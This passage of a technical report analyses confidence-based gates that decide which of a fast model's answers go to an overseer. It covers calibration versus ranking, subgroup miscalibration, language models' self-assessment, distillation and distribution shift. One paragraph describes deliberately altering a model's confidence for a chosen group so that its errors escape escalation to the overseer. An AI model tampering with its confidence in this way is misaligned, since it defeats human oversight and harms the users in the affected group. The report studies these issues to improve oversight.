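With the constant score, the gate chooses its 10,000 queries at random, so it catches about a tenth of the errors. The two-level score produces the gate in the worked example. It is also perfectly calibrated, apart from rounding, because the fast model is right on 68% of the escalated queries and 99.1% of the kept ones. The score in the last row is badly calibrated, since answers scored 0.60 are always right and those scored 0.55 are always wrong. But it ranks every wrong answer below every right one, which is enough for the gate to escalate all 4,000 errors.

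### Rescaling and reordering

Many calibration methods adjust an existing score with a function fitted on labelled examples. If that function is strictly increasing, the queries stay in the same order, so a gate that keeps the top 90% keeps the same queries as before, with the same silent errors.

The result is different if the operator holds the threshold fixed instead of the coverage. Suppose a model is overconfident and a correction lowers all its scores. Fewer queries then clear a threshold of 0.98, so the gate escalates more of them and selective risk will probably fall. Raising the threshold on the old scores would have had the same effect. Calibration helps an operator find the threshold that meets a risk limit without making the gate better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

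Some corrections make the ranking of queries worse. Histogram binning replaces all the scores within a range with a single value. This can improve calibration, but queries that previously had different scores are now tied, and the gate must choose among them at random.

Temperature scaling, the most widely used correction, is a borderline case. A network gives each possible answer a raw score, called a logit, and turns these into probabilities. Temperature scaling first divides every logit by the same number *T*. With two possible answers, confidence depends only on the difference between two logits, so dividing by *T* cannot change the order of the queries. With three or more, it can. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, give an example with three possible answers:

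| Logits | Confidence at *T* = 1 | Confidence at *T* = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| −2, −3, −3 | 0.576 | 0.411 |
| 0, −0.1, −3 | 0.512 | 0.428 |

The query in the top row has two weak alternatives, while the one below it has a single strong alternative. Raising the temperature gives the weak alternatives more weight, which reverses the order of the two queries.

Rabanser and Papernot argue that such swaps are rare because two queries' confidence values are equal only at isolated temperatures. That argument is weak, since two queries that swap order at one temperature can stay swapped at higher ones. Their measurements are better evidence that the effect is small.

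### The gap to a perfect gate

To measure how well a gate orders its queries, Rabanser and Papernot compare it with a perfect gate, which keeps all the fast model's right answers before any wrong ones. If the fast model's accuracy on all queries is $a$, the perfect gate's accuracy on kept queries at coverage $c$ is

$$\overline{\text{acc}}(c) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } c \le a, \\ a/c & \text{if } c > a. \end{cases}$$

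In the worked example, $a$ is 0.96 and $c$ is 0.90, so a perfect gate would make no silent errors. The actual gate is 99.11% accurate on the queries it keeps, 0.89 percentage points below a perfect gate. At 98% coverage, even a perfect gate would keep 2,000 of the 4,000 wrong answers, because it could escalate only 2,000 queries.

They show that five sources of error together limit the size of the gap:

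$$\text{gap}(c) \le \varepsilon_{\text{noise}} + \varepsilon_{\text{model}} + \varepsilon_{\text{rank}} + \varepsilon_{\text{sample}} + \varepsilon_{\text{residual}}.$$

- Label noise is the error that remains even for the best possible model, because the query does not determine the right answer.
- Model limits are the ways in which the fast model falls short of that best possible model on the queries the gate keeps.
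- Ranking error is the accuracy lost because the gate keeps the wrong queries.
- Sampling error comes from measuring the gate on a limited number of test queries. It shrinks with the square root of that number.
- The residual covers imperfect training and differences between the test queries and those the system meets in use.

Let $K$ be the set of queries that the gate keeps, and let $K^*$ be the set of the same size with the highest values of $f(x)$, the fast model's chance of being right. The ranking error is

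$$\varepsilon_{\text{rank}}(c) = \mathbb{E}[f(x) \mid x \in K^*] - \mathbb{E}[f(x) \mid x \in K].$$

Suppose the fast model's chances of answering four queries correctly are 0.99, 0.95, 0.90 and 0.60, and the gate can keep two. Keeping the first two gives the highest average, 0.97. If the gate keeps the queries with 0.99 and 0.60 instead, the average is 0.795, so the ranking error is 0.175.

A better ranking could remove anywhere from all of the gap to none of it, depending on why the fast model makes mistakes. If every query has one right answer and the fast model always answers it the same way, $f(x)$ is either 0 or 1. The ranking error is then the whole gap, which is 0.89 points in the worked example. Now suppose instead that the 4,000 errors fall at random among 20,000 ambiguous queries, each with an 80% chance of a right answer. Even with a perfect ranking, a gate with 90% coverage has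 to keep 10,000 of the ambiguous queries, and about 2,000 of their answers will be wrong. The ranking error is zero, but label noise leaves a gap of 2.2 points.

Sampling error can matter even with a test set of ordinary size. An operator who uses 1,000 queries to set a threshold for 90% coverage will typically miss the target by about one percentage point, so the overseer might receive from 9,000 to 11,000 queries a day. Among the roughly 900 test queries kept, the operator would expect to find eight errors at a selective risk of 0.89%, but could easily find five or eleven by chance.

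The formula gives an upper limit, so the five terms can add up to more than the actual gap. The terms also affect each other. A larger fast model usually makes fewer mistakes and gives more informative confidence scores, so an improvement after switching models does not show which term shrank. Rabanser and Papernot acknowledge this. Their measure also counts every error as equally serious.

### Which methods narrowed the gap

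*Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*, a doctoral thesis by Rabanser (2025), reports the clearest test. It used CIFAR-100, a collection of small images in 100 categories. The test compared a network's plain confidence with temperature scaling, self-adaptive training (which changes the training labels of uncertain images as training proceeds), and an ensemble (which averages the outputs of five separately trained networks). The gap in this table is averaged over all levels of coverage, so 0.086 means an average shortfall of 8.6 percentage points.

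| Method | Small network, gap | Small network, calibration error | ResNet-18, gap | ResNet-18, calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain confidence | 0.086 | 0.142 | 0.033 | 0.052 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.085 | 0.008 | 0.033 | 0.045 |
| Self-adaptive training | 0.081 | 0.116 | 0.028 | 0.034 |
| Ensemble of five | 0.065 | 0.019 | 0.026 | 0.026 |

On the small network, temperature scaling removed 94% of the calibration error but only about 1% of the gap. The ensemble had more than twice as much calibration error but cut the gap by 24%. An operator who chose between them by calibration error would have picked temperature scaling, the worse gate.

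Replacing the small network with ResNet-18, a larger standard design, reduced the gap more than any change of method did. An even larger network had a gap of 0.031 with plain confidence, barely smaller than ResNet-18's.

Like semantic entropy, the ensemble needs several answers to every query. Rabanser's thesis proposes a method that needs only one training run. It saves copies of the network during training and gives low scores to inputs on which the late copies disagree with the final version. On three of four image collections, its gap was within 0.003 of an ensemble's. The method still has to run several copies on each query.

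Rabanser and Papernot also ran small tests with Gemma 3 language models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test. The average gap was 0.107 for the model with 4 billion parameters and 0.082 for the one with 12 billion. Temperature scaling again improved calibration without narrowing the gap, while an ensemble of five fine-tuned copies improved both. For the smaller model, the gap was 0.018 on the quarter of questions classed as easiest and 0.316 on the quarter classed as noisiest. They attribute this difference to label noise, but they sorted the questions by how well people and language models agreed on them. Disagreement may also arise because a question is hard, so the result does not isolate noise. The tests used only the first token of multiple-choice answers, so they provide little evidence about long written answers.

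In the image experiments, the gap also grew when the test images differed more from the training images. The residual term covers this kind of error.

An operator can test for ranking error by training a second, small network to predict the fast model's mistakes from the fast model's internal activations. If this network predicts them better than the fast model's own confidence does, the activations contain information that the gate is not using. Rabanser and Papernot ran this test on ResNet-18. On CIFAR-10, which has only ten categories, the second network gained almost nothing over the course of training. On CIFAR-100, it gained a lot over plain and temperature-scaled confidence, but little over self-adaptive training or the ensemble. On car photographs, only the ensemble left little room for improvement. The test needs labelled examples and can miss errors that are not reflected in the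 activations.

### A badly judged subgroup

Calibration is an average over all queries with a given score, so a score can be calibrated even if the fast model does badly on some group of those queries. In the worked example, the 90,000 kept queries have a score of 0.991 and include 800 errors. Suppose 3,000 of those queries are in a language the fast model handles poorly, and it gets 400 of them wrong.

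| Kept queries | Number | Wrong | Stated confidence | Actual accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poorly handled language | 3,000 | 400 | 99.1% | 86.7% |
| All others | 87,000 | 400 | 99.1% | 99.5% |
| Total | 90,000 | 800 | 99.1% | 99.1% |

The score is too high for the smaller group and slightly too low for everyone else. These errors cancel, so the score looks perfectly calibrated overall, but speakers of that language get wrong answers 29 times as often as other users. A calibration test on 1,000 kept queries would include about 33 from the group, and around four of those would have wrong answers. An operator who did not split the results by language would see about nine wrong answers in 1,000, as the score predicts.

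Once the operator knows about the group, escalating it is an efficient fix. Escalating all 3,000 of its queries sends the overseer 400 more errors, or one for every 7.5 escalations, while escalating 3,000 kept queries at random would catch about 27. *Multiple Reject Thresholds*, an older study of classifying satellite and aerial images, supports treating groups differently. It shows that Chow's single threshold no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposes separate thresholds for different classes of data.

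Multicalibration is a stricter standard that requires the score to be calibrated within each of many groups as well as overall. For a list of groups $G$, it requires

$$\Pr[h(x) = y \mid s(x) = v,\ x \in G] = v \quad \text{for every } v \text{ and every } G \text{ on the list.}$$

In the example, a list of groups that included the language would expose the problem immediately, but a list of age groups might miss it. The network that predicts the fast model's mistakes can help because it looks for any pattern in the activations, so nobody has to name the group first. Rabanser and Papernot cite work showing that a predictor can substantially beat the model's own estimate of its errors only if the model is miscalibrated on some group.

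Very rare cases are harder, as an experiment in Rabanser's thesis illustrates. It used 1,000 training points from one class and a single, distant point from another. Ordinary training classified the outlier correctly. Models trained with differential privacy, a technique that limits how much any one training example can influence a model, all misclassified it, and stronger privacy made them more confident in the wrong answer. Stronger privacy would therefore make a confidence-based gate more likely to keep such a query. Because the outlier is the only example of its kind, the error would hardly affect any measure of average calibration.

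Someone can also make a model's confidence miscalibrated for a particular group on purpose. Rabanser describes a lender that trains its model to be less confident about certain applicants while still predicting their outcomes correctly. Those applicants then face long reviews because the model is supposedly uncertain about them, and an audit of accuracy finds nothing wrong. Testing calibration can reveal the tampering if the test data include enough people from the affected group. The thesis proves that whoever sets a network's weights can change its confidence by any amount in a chosen region of inputs. In an escalation scheme, the same technique could raise the model's confidence for a chosen group so that its errors on that group are not sent to the overseer.

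## How well language models judge their own limits

A gate needs a score that is lower for the fast model's wrong answers than for its right ones. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 have measured many such scores on familiar tasks, mostly general questions, mathematics and programming. Models' stated confidence is nearly always too high. How well the scores rank right answers above wrong ones varies much more, from barely better than chance on long programming tasks to good on several standard benchmarks after suitable training.

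### Where the scores come from

Besides semantic entropy, a gate can use five signals.

| Signal | How the gate obtains it | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | Prompts the model for its chance of being right | A few extra words, or a second request |
| Token probabilities | Reads how strongly the model favoured the words it wrote, or "yes" when asked if its answer is correct | Access to the model's output probabilities |
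| Agreement between samples | Draws several answers and takes the share that match the most common one | Several answers to every query |
| Length of reasoning | Counts the words or word fragments written before the answer | A model that reasons in writing |
| Probe | Feeds the model's internal activations to a small predictor | Access to the activations and labelled examples |

### Predicting success on coding tasks

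Programming is a good way to check a model's stated confidence because automated tests settle whether it succeeded. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had three models attempt 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of software changes that affect about four files on average. A separate copy of the same model then estimated the chance of success, either from the task and the existing code or from the finished patch. In another version, the copy had to look for bugs in the patch before giving an estimate. The copies could read the code but not run it.

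The table gives the average estimate, with the AUROC in brackets (0.5 is chance).

| Model | Actual success | Estimate before the work | Estimate from the patch | Estimate after looking for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% (0.62) | 73% (0.58) | 61% (0.55) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% (0.53) | 77% (0.51) | 62% (0.57) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% (0.64) | 61% (0.55) | 47% (0.64) |

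The models are clearly overconfident, but the AUROC figures are less certain because they come from only 100 tasks. For GPT-5.2-Codex judging finished patches, the 95% interval runs from 0.46 to 0.70, which includes 0.5, the score expected from chance. All three models ranked tasks slightly better before the work than after it, though no single difference was significant. One possible reason is that seeing a plausible patch makes a model more confident. On a task involving a web browser's dark mode, the patch failed even though the estimated chance of success had risen from 45% before the work to 82% after it.

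In ordinary reviews of finished patches, 72% of the failures received an estimated chance of success of at least 70%. A gate that accepted every patch with an estimate that high would have let those failures through as silent errors. Looking for bugs first reduced the share from 72% to 45%, but raised the cost of a review from $0.23 to $0.52.

For GPT-5.2-Codex, the bug search lowered the estimates by about the same amount on good patches as on bad ones, so the ranking did not improve. Rescaling the model's ordinary estimates to fit actual outcomes gave much better calibration, with an error of 0.01 compared with 0.30 for the bug search. For the other two models, the estimates fell more on bad patches than on good ones, which would help a gate, but the sample was too small to rule out chance.

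Asking several models would not have solved the problem. Before the work began, all three models predicted the same outcome on 87% of tasks, and only 13% of those shared predictions were right. A system that escalated tasks only when the models disagreed would have missed most of the failures.

Kaddour and colleagues also collected estimates during the work. Claude's average estimate fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three-quarters. It fell by similar amounts on tasks that later succeeded and tasks that later failed, so falling confidence would have been a poor trigger for escalation.

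An earlier study found somewhat better rankings on shorter tasks. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked models to predict their success on 1,140 short Python tasks before attempting them. Every model was overconfident, but most ranked the tasks better than chance. More capable Claude models were less overconfident than weaker ones, but the GPT and Llama families showed no such trend. An operator therefore cannot assume that replacing the fast model with a stronger one will improve the gate.

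Barkan's group also tested longer tasks, using SWE-bench Verified, another benchmark of software changes, and asked ten models for an estimate after every step. Only four were significantly better at ranking their successes above their failures at the end than at the start. The Claude Sonnet models became more confident as they worked, whereas Opus 4.5 became less confident in the test by Kaddour's group. The two tests used different models and tasks, and Barkan's group asked the working model itself for the estimate, while Kaddour's group asked a separate copy.

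Another of their experiments resembles an escalation decision. They offered each model nine coding contracts in a row, chosen so that the model could complete about half of them. A model that accepted a contract earned a dollar for success and lost a dollar for failure, and it was told the result before the next offer. By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting only about half of the offers, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour and roughly broke even. Sonnet had not become better at ranking the tasks, but it could already tell them apart to some extent, and failing made it more selective.

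The models' decisions were broadly rational given their own estimates, so the losses came from estimates that were too high. Learning from feedback would be harder in an escalation scheme, where a model gets no feedback on the queries it keeps.

### Stated confidence and repeated sampling

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, compared stated confidence with agreement between samples. They drew 20 answers from GPT-5-mini for each of 1,886 questions covering general knowledge, fact-checking, long documents and the detection of deception. They measured stated confidence as the average confidence given in the answers that matched the most common answer. They measured agreement as the share of answers that matched the most common answer or, for free-text questions, with a score based on semantic entropy.

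After correction on held-out questions, stated confidence had the lower Brier score, 0.174. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A model that is right 69% of the time would score about 0.21 by giving every answer a confidence of 0.69, so the improvement over constant confidence is modest. The comparison also doesn't show that a single request is as good as sampling, because the stated confidence was an average over many answers.

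The researchers then used these scores to decide whether to take the model's answer or that of people recruited online. The combined system got 69.3% of the test questions right, compared with 68.9% for the model alone. People were right and the model wrong on 8.9% of questions, so choosing perfectly between the two would have raised accuracy to about 78%. The researchers attribute much of the shortfall to confidence scores that were similar for right and wrong answers.

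Low confidence scores still picked out questions that the model often got wrong. On a test sample of the lowest-confidence questions from each source, the model was right only 37.7% of the time. The overseers did even worse on those questions when working without help, answering only 28.4% correctly. Expert overseers might have gained more from the same gate.

### When deferral helped

Zellinger and Thomson (2025) report a more favourable case in *Fail Fast, or Ask*. They used the length of a model's reasoning as the signal, because models tend to write more on problems that are hard for them. The gate sent the queries with the longest reasoning to a human expert.

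The test used 500 problems from the hardest level of MATH, a collection of competition problems. Qwen3-235B got 2.8% of them wrong. After the gate escalated 7.5% of the problems, the error rate on the rest was about 1%. The roughly 38 escalated problems included about nine of the model's 14 errors, while a random 38 would have included about one. When the gate escalated a fifth of the problems for DeepSeek R1, accuracy on the rest rose from 94% to 97%, with most of the gain coming from the first 7.5% escalated.

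The same signal did not work for OpenAI's o3, which used about 2,200 reasoning tokens (words or word fragments) per problem, compared with nearly 11,000 for Qwen3. Zellinger and Thomson suspect that OpenAI weakened the link between reasoning length and uncertainty when it optimised the reasoning process. A developer who trains a model to reason more briefly could make the gate less reliable without affecting the model's accuracy.

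The experiment assumes that the human expert is always right, so it measures errors only on kept problems.

Measuring the length of the reasoning also means waiting for a slow model to finish. To save time, Zellinger and Thomson had Llama 3.1 405B, which doesn't reason at length, try each problem first. Llama then did a yes-or-no check of its own answer, and depending on the result, the system kept the answer, passed the problem to the reasoning model or sent it straight to the human. With Llama handling half of the problems, response times fell by 26% for DeepSeek R1 and 28% for Qwen3. But the error rate on problems the system didn't escalate to the human, averaged over escalation rates from 0% to 20%, rose from about 4% to 7% with R1 and from about 1% to 4% with Qwen3. Llama alone got 30.6% of the problems wrong, and its self-check didn't catch enough of those errors to match the accuracy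 of the reasoning models.

### What the activations contain

A probe trained on a model's activations can find information that the model does not express in its output. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) compares such a probe with the stated confidence of Qwen3-14B. In the lowest of ten bands of cases, the model was right 14.1% of the time but stated an average confidence of 67.5%, while the probe gave 19.1%.

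*Task-Specific Knowledge Distillation via Intermediate Probes* (2026) reports a similar contrast on AQuA-RAT, a set of multiple-choice algebra questions. The language model's confidence averaged 74.5%, but its accuracy was only 44.7%. A probe that chose answers directly from the model's activations was better calibrated and more accurate, with an average confidence of 52% and an accuracy of 50.3%.

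Probes can also help choose which model answers a query. In *Optimizing Reasoning Efficiency through Prompt Difficulty Prediction*, Zhao, Kapusuzoglu and colleagues trained small predictors on the activations of s1.1-32B, a reasoning model, to estimate how hard each mathematics problem was or whether a given model would solve it. Their system then sent the problem to the smallest model likely to succeed. It matched the accuracy of s1.1-32B with significantly less computation.

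These results suggest that some overconfidence arises when a model puts its internal state into words. If so, better gates may be possible. But the probes were trained on labelled examples, so their success on familiar questions is weak evidence that they would work on queries unlike those examples.

### Questions with no good answer

Some queries should go to an overseer because they have no definite answer as asked. For example, nobody can work out a dog's dose from a prescription per kilogram without knowing the dog's weight. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 collections of such questions, mixed with answerable ones. The unanswerable ones had missing information, false premises, outdated facts or answers that nobody knows. The paper mainly measured how often a model did not give a definite answer to these unanswerable questions.

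Abstention scores ranged from nearly perfect on one set of unknowable questions to nearly zero on a set of medical questions with missing details. Increasing the size of Llama 3.1 from 8 billion to 405 billion parameters barely changed the scores. Another language model judged whether each response counted as abstaining and matched human labels 88% of the time, so small differences between models mean little.

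A prompt describing when to abstain helped without causing many needless abstentions. An operator can therefore get some improvement with little effort by adding such a prompt, though Kirichenko and colleagues doubt that it fixes the underlying problem.

Language models have some idea of how much they know. Prato, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know How Much They Know?*, asked models to list everything they knew about a topic and checked whether they gave too little, too much or the right amount. All the models they tested could judge how much they knew once they were large enough. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) argues that reasoning models represent internally whether a problem is solvable, but fail to abstain when it isn't. If that is right, better knowledge of their limits would not be enough to make these models escalate, and training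 would also have to connect that knowledge to the decision.

### Does training on reasoning help?

The evidence on reasoning is mixed, partly because the studies measure different things. Kirichenko's group compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from. The reasoning models abstained 24% less on average, even on mathematics and science questions. Letting them reason at greater length improved their accuracy but generally made abstention worse. Their written reasoning often expressed doubt before ending in a definite answer. Counting that doubt as abstention caught more of the unanswerable questions but also flagged more of the answerable ones.

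By contrast, *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (2025) found that reasoning models' stated confidence was better calibrated than that of ordinary models, and that it improved as the reasoning went on. Ordinary models also improved when the prompt included three examples of slow reasoning, which suggests that the benefit comes from the reasoning itself. But in the study by Barkan and colleagues, reasoning models predicted their own success on long coding tasks no better than other models did.

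These findings are compatible, because a model may give better confidence scores on questions that have answers and still be less likely to abstain on questions that don't. Reasoning could therefore improve a gate that uses a separate score but worsen one that relies on the model itself to choose escalation.

The training method also matters. In *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, Li, Du and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the same mathematics problems, each with a different method. The first version imitated a larger teacher model's correct solutions. The second wrote its own solutions and learned to match the teacher's probabilities for each token in them, a method called on-policy distillation. The third was trained by reinforcement learning, with rewards for correct final answers.

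The researchers measured confidence by how concentrated the model's probabilities were on a few possible next tokens. Before the model began reasoning, they used this measure to predict which problems it would solve. After it had reasoned, they used the measure to choose among many attempts at the same problem. The table shows averages over four benchmarks.

| Training | AUROC before reasoning | Accuracy, vote of all attempts | Accuracy, vote of the most confident 10% |
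|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 0.594 | 46.2% | 46.4% |
| Imitation of correct solutions | 0.526 | 59.8% | 54.4% |
| On-policy distillation | 0.644 | 58.5% | 53.5% |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.320 | 57.4% | 62.8% |

After reinforcement learning, the model's confidence before reasoning predicted its success worse than chance. The AUROC was 0.320, so the model was usually more confident on problems it went on to fail than on problems it solved, and a gate using that confidence score would tend to escalate the easy problems. Two of the four benchmarks were very small, but the AUROC was below 0.5 on all four and 0.255 on the largest.

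The same model's confidence was most useful for picking good attempts once the reasoning was complete. This is encouraging, but a gate has to rank different problems, which is harder than choosing among attempts at one problem. An operator who retrains a fast model should at least check the gate again, because a signal that worked before may now point the wrong way.

Training can also target self-assessment directly. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on seven benchmarks and on examples of judging whether an answer was correct. For the longer questions, the training answers were the model's own correct solutions. The resulting confidence scores had an average AUROC of 0.879 and a calibration error of 0.034, among the best results in recent work. Reinforcement learning on the same tasks narrowed the gap between confidence and accuracy mainly by raising accuracy. The training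 covered the same kinds of task as the test, so the result shows what is possible on familiar queries.

### The distilled model

Distillation may teach a student model to sound as sure as its teacher. Suppose a slow system solves a problem by checking every step and states the answer firmly. A student trained on that answer learns the firm wording but may not be able to do the checking. The example doesn't show the student where its imitation will fail, because that depends on the student's abilities.

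This argument is stronger for stated confidence than for token probabilities. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) trained small student models on only the token that a teacher model considered most likely at each point in a text. The students' probabilities became calibrated to the teacher's choices, so a token given a probability of 70% matched the teacher's choice about 70% of the time. On familiar text, such a student's probabilities can show where it is likely to differ from its teacher. Students trained on the teacher's full set of probabilities were not calibrated in this way.

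Even a student calibrated in this way estimates its agreement with its teacher rather than its accuracy. If it matches the teacher on 95% of a group of questions and the teacher is right on 80% of them, the student's accuracy on those questions could be anywhere from 75% to 85%. The experiment also covered only single-token prediction, so it is indirect evidence about complete answers.

There is direct evidence that overconfidence passes from teacher to student. On the algebra questions in *Task-Specific Knowledge Distillation via Intermediate Probes*, a student trained on the overconfident teacher's probabilities had an average confidence of 48% and an accuracy of 26.6%, compared with 35.5% and 29.4% for a student trained on the better-calibrated probe. Both students were weak, since guessing among five options gives 20% accuracy. These averages also don't show whether either student was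 better at ranking its answers by how likely they were to be correct.

*From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* trained copies of Qwen3-14B on different confidence labels. In the band where the original model was right 14.1% of the time, a copy trained on the original's stated confidence stated 75.6% confidence, and a copy trained on a probe's scores stated 29.5%. The source of the labels accounted for most of the difference, so developers can reduce inherited overconfidence by choosing better labels.

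Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, explain why a teacher's confidence is the wrong target. In the methods they study, the teacher is the same model as the student with extra material, such as a worked solution. Let $f(x)$ be the student's chance of answering query $x$ correctly, and $g(x,z)$ the teacher's chance when it also has the material $z$. If the material helps on average, then

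$$\mathbb{E}[g(x,z) - f(x)] > 0.$$

A student that learns to report the teacher's confidence will therefore be overconfident. If the student can solve half of a set of problems, and the teacher can solve 95% of them when it sees the solutions, the student will learn to report 95% confidence. The same should happen when a fast model imitates a slower system, because the slower system's extra work helps it as the solutions help the teacher. The experiments did not test that case.

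The paper's results are more mixed than its summary, which describes distillation as worsening overconfidence. On science questions, distillation from demonstrations raised Qwen3-8B's average stated confidence from 89.7% to 97.2%, but its accuracy rose more, from 31.0% to 49.1%. The gap between confidence and accuracy shrank in all eight comparisons of a distilled model with its original.

The effect on ranking was mixed. The researchers measured how often a right answer received higher confidence than a wrong one, with no credit for ties. When Qwen3-8B was learning to use software tools, distillation reduced this figure from 0.396 to 0.085. Its average confidence was then 99.6%, so most answers had practically the same score, which would have given a gate little help in telling right answers from wrong ones. The ranking also got worse for Olmo-3-7B on science questions, but it improved in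 the other two comparisons of the same method.

Their remedy is to let the student attempt each training question several times, measure how often it succeeds, and train it to state that rate instead of the teacher's confidence. Eight attempts per question were enough. On the tool-use task, Qwen3-8B's average confidence fell to 69.9%, close to its accuracy of 70.6%, and the ranking figure rose to 0.555. On science questions, the method overcorrected, leaving confidence at 38.2%, below the accuracy of 50.0%. Accuracy stayed about the same or improved. The method needs a way to check answers during training, which is hardest to find for the tasks that iterated amplification is meant to handle.

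Li and colleagues compared two ways of training a student model with the same teacher and the same problems. Imitating the teacher's correct solutions made the student worse at predicting which problems it would solve, while learning from the teacher's probabilities on the student's own attempts made it better. One plausible reason is that a student trained only on correct solutions never sees the kinds of mistake it makes, although the experiment did not isolate that cause.

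Much less is known about distilled models that carry out long tasks. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) calls the transfer of calibration to smaller agents "largely untested" and gives two reasons it may not transfer well. Small imitation errors build up over many steps and take the student into situations the teacher would not have reached. A confidence score fitted to the teacher will also be too high wherever the teacher would have recovered from a mistake and the student cannot.

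## What happens when the queries change

Most of the results so far come from gates tested on the kinds of query they were built for. In use, customers bring new topics and old facts go out of date. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025), a survey, reports that language models lose accuracy when the language, subject or task changes, and that the loss can be abrupt when the new queries use highly specialised jargon. A fast model needs more oversight after such a change, but it gets more only if the gate escalates the queries the model now gets wrong.

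### Three ways queries can shift

A distribution shift is a difference between the queries a system was built and tested on and those it receives in use. It can take three forms, each of which affects a gate differently.

New kinds of query may arrive, as when a tax service built for employees starts to receive questions from farmers. The fast model makes more mistakes on these questions, and its confidence is extrapolated from questions about salaries. If that confidence is low, the gate escalates the farmers' questions and the system works as intended. If it is high, the gate lets the fast model's answers through, and the mistakes become silent errors.

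The right answer to a familiar query may also change, as when a government raises a tax rate. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), which covers small models for fast decisions, gives the example of a company updating its safety criteria. The gate's score depends on the query and the fast model. Neither has changed, so the gate makes the same decisions as before. Looking for unusual queries doesn't help, because these queries are familiar. Escalation may not help either if the overseer is a larger model that also learned the old tax rate.

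Finally, the share of hard queries may change. Near a filing deadline, the tax service might receive a larger share of complicated returns, though these are no harder than before. More queries then fall below the gate's threshold and are escalated, but more hard queries also clear it by chance, so silent errors rise too.

### The same service after a shift

Suppose that in the hypothetical service with 100,000 queries a day, the fast model's errors rise from 4,000 to 10,000. The gate still escalates 10,000 queries but catches only half of the errors. The last column shows a milder case, in which only the share of hard queries has changed. In that case, the gate catches 80% of errors and needlessly escalates 7.1% of right answers, the same rates as before the shift.

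| | Before the shift | Gate catches half | Gate as good as before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast model's errors | 4,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Queries escalated | 10,000 | 10,000 | 14,375 |
| Errors escalated | 3,200 | 5,000 | 8,000 |
| Silent errors | 800 | 5,000 | 2,000 |
| Error rate on kept queries | 0.9% | 5.6% | 2.3% |
| Errors the overseer corrects | 3,040 | 4,750 | 7,600 |
| Wrong answers from the whole service | 960 | 5,250 | 2,400 |

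When the gate catches half the errors, silent errors rise from 800 to 5,000, but the escalation rate stays the same. An operator who watches only that rate would see nothing wrong. The number of corrections is a better warning sign, since the overseer now changes 4,750 answers a day instead of 3,040.

Errors can also increase without any change in the escalation log. Suppose a tax rate changes, and 6,000 answers that the fast model gives with high confidence become wrong. The gate still escalates the same 10,000 queries, and the overseer still makes the same 3,040 corrections, but there are now 6,800 silent errors.

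In the milder case, the rise to 14,375 escalations is a useful warning. An operator who knows that the gate still catches 80% of errors and escalates 7.1% of right answers can use the new escalation rate to calculate that the fast model's error rate has risen to 10%. But the same calculation fails when the gate has got worse. At 10,000 escalations, it gives an error rate of 4%, as if nothing had changed. An operator who always escalates the 10,000 lowest-scoring queries gets no warning from the escalation rate, because it cannot rise.

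### Why an old threshold stops working

With a calibrated score, a threshold of 0.98 limits errors on kept queries to 2%, but only if the queries are like those used to set the threshold. The score is always calculated the same way, but the share of right answers at each score can change when different queries arrive or when the right answers to them change.

The effect is easiest to calculate when only the share of hard queries changes. Assume that wrong answers receive the same spread of scores as before, and so do right answers. Let $q$ be the old chance that an answer with a given score is wrong, and let the fast model's overall error rate change from $\pi$ to $\pi'$. The new chance $q'$ then satisfies

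$$\frac{q'}{1-q'} = \frac{q}{1-q} \cdot \frac{\pi'/(1-\pi')}{\pi/(1-\pi)}.$$

A rise in the overall error rate from 4% to 10% multiplies the odds of a wrong answer by 2.67 at every score. Answers with a score of 0.98 used to be wrong 2% of the time and are now wrong 5.2% of the time. The operator would have to raise the threshold to about 0.992 to bring the error rate at the threshold back to 2%.

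*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* describes this correction in terms of log-odds and warns that calibration can deteriorate faster than accuracy. In its hypothetical example, a model stays 90% accurate while its calibration error rises from 3% to 15%. The correction requires the new error rate, which the operator does not know. If the gate has become worse at ranking queries, no single adjustment to the threshold will restore the old trade-off between silent errors and escalations.

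*Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) tested thresholds on questions that were easier or harder than those used to set them. The target was an error rate of at most 10%. With a threshold set on easy questions, a Qwen model's error rate on hard ones was 23.3%. With a threshold set on hard questions, the system abstained on nearly all the easy ones. A cautious threshold therefore avoids silent errors but sends almost everything to the overseer.

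The result of this kind of test depends on how researchers define "hard". In another version of the experiment, the threshold set on easy questions led the system to abstain on every hard one, which looks safe. The 23.3% figure appeared only when a separate reference model's score determined which questions were hard. A test that defines difficulty by the fast model's own score can leave out the queries that matter most, the hard ones on which that model is confident.

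A single threshold can also hide differences between groups whose shares of the queries may change. *One Threshold Does Not Fit All Languages* (2026) compared one threshold for all languages with a separate threshold for each. The shared threshold missed its reliability target in the harder languages and was stricter than necessary in those with plenty of training data. If queries in the harder languages become more common, the overall error rate will rise even though performance within each language is unchanged. Separate thresholds met the target in every language, but the share of inputs sent for human review varied greatly between languages. Setting them also requires a few labelled examples from each language, so it can't be done in advance for a language nobody expected.

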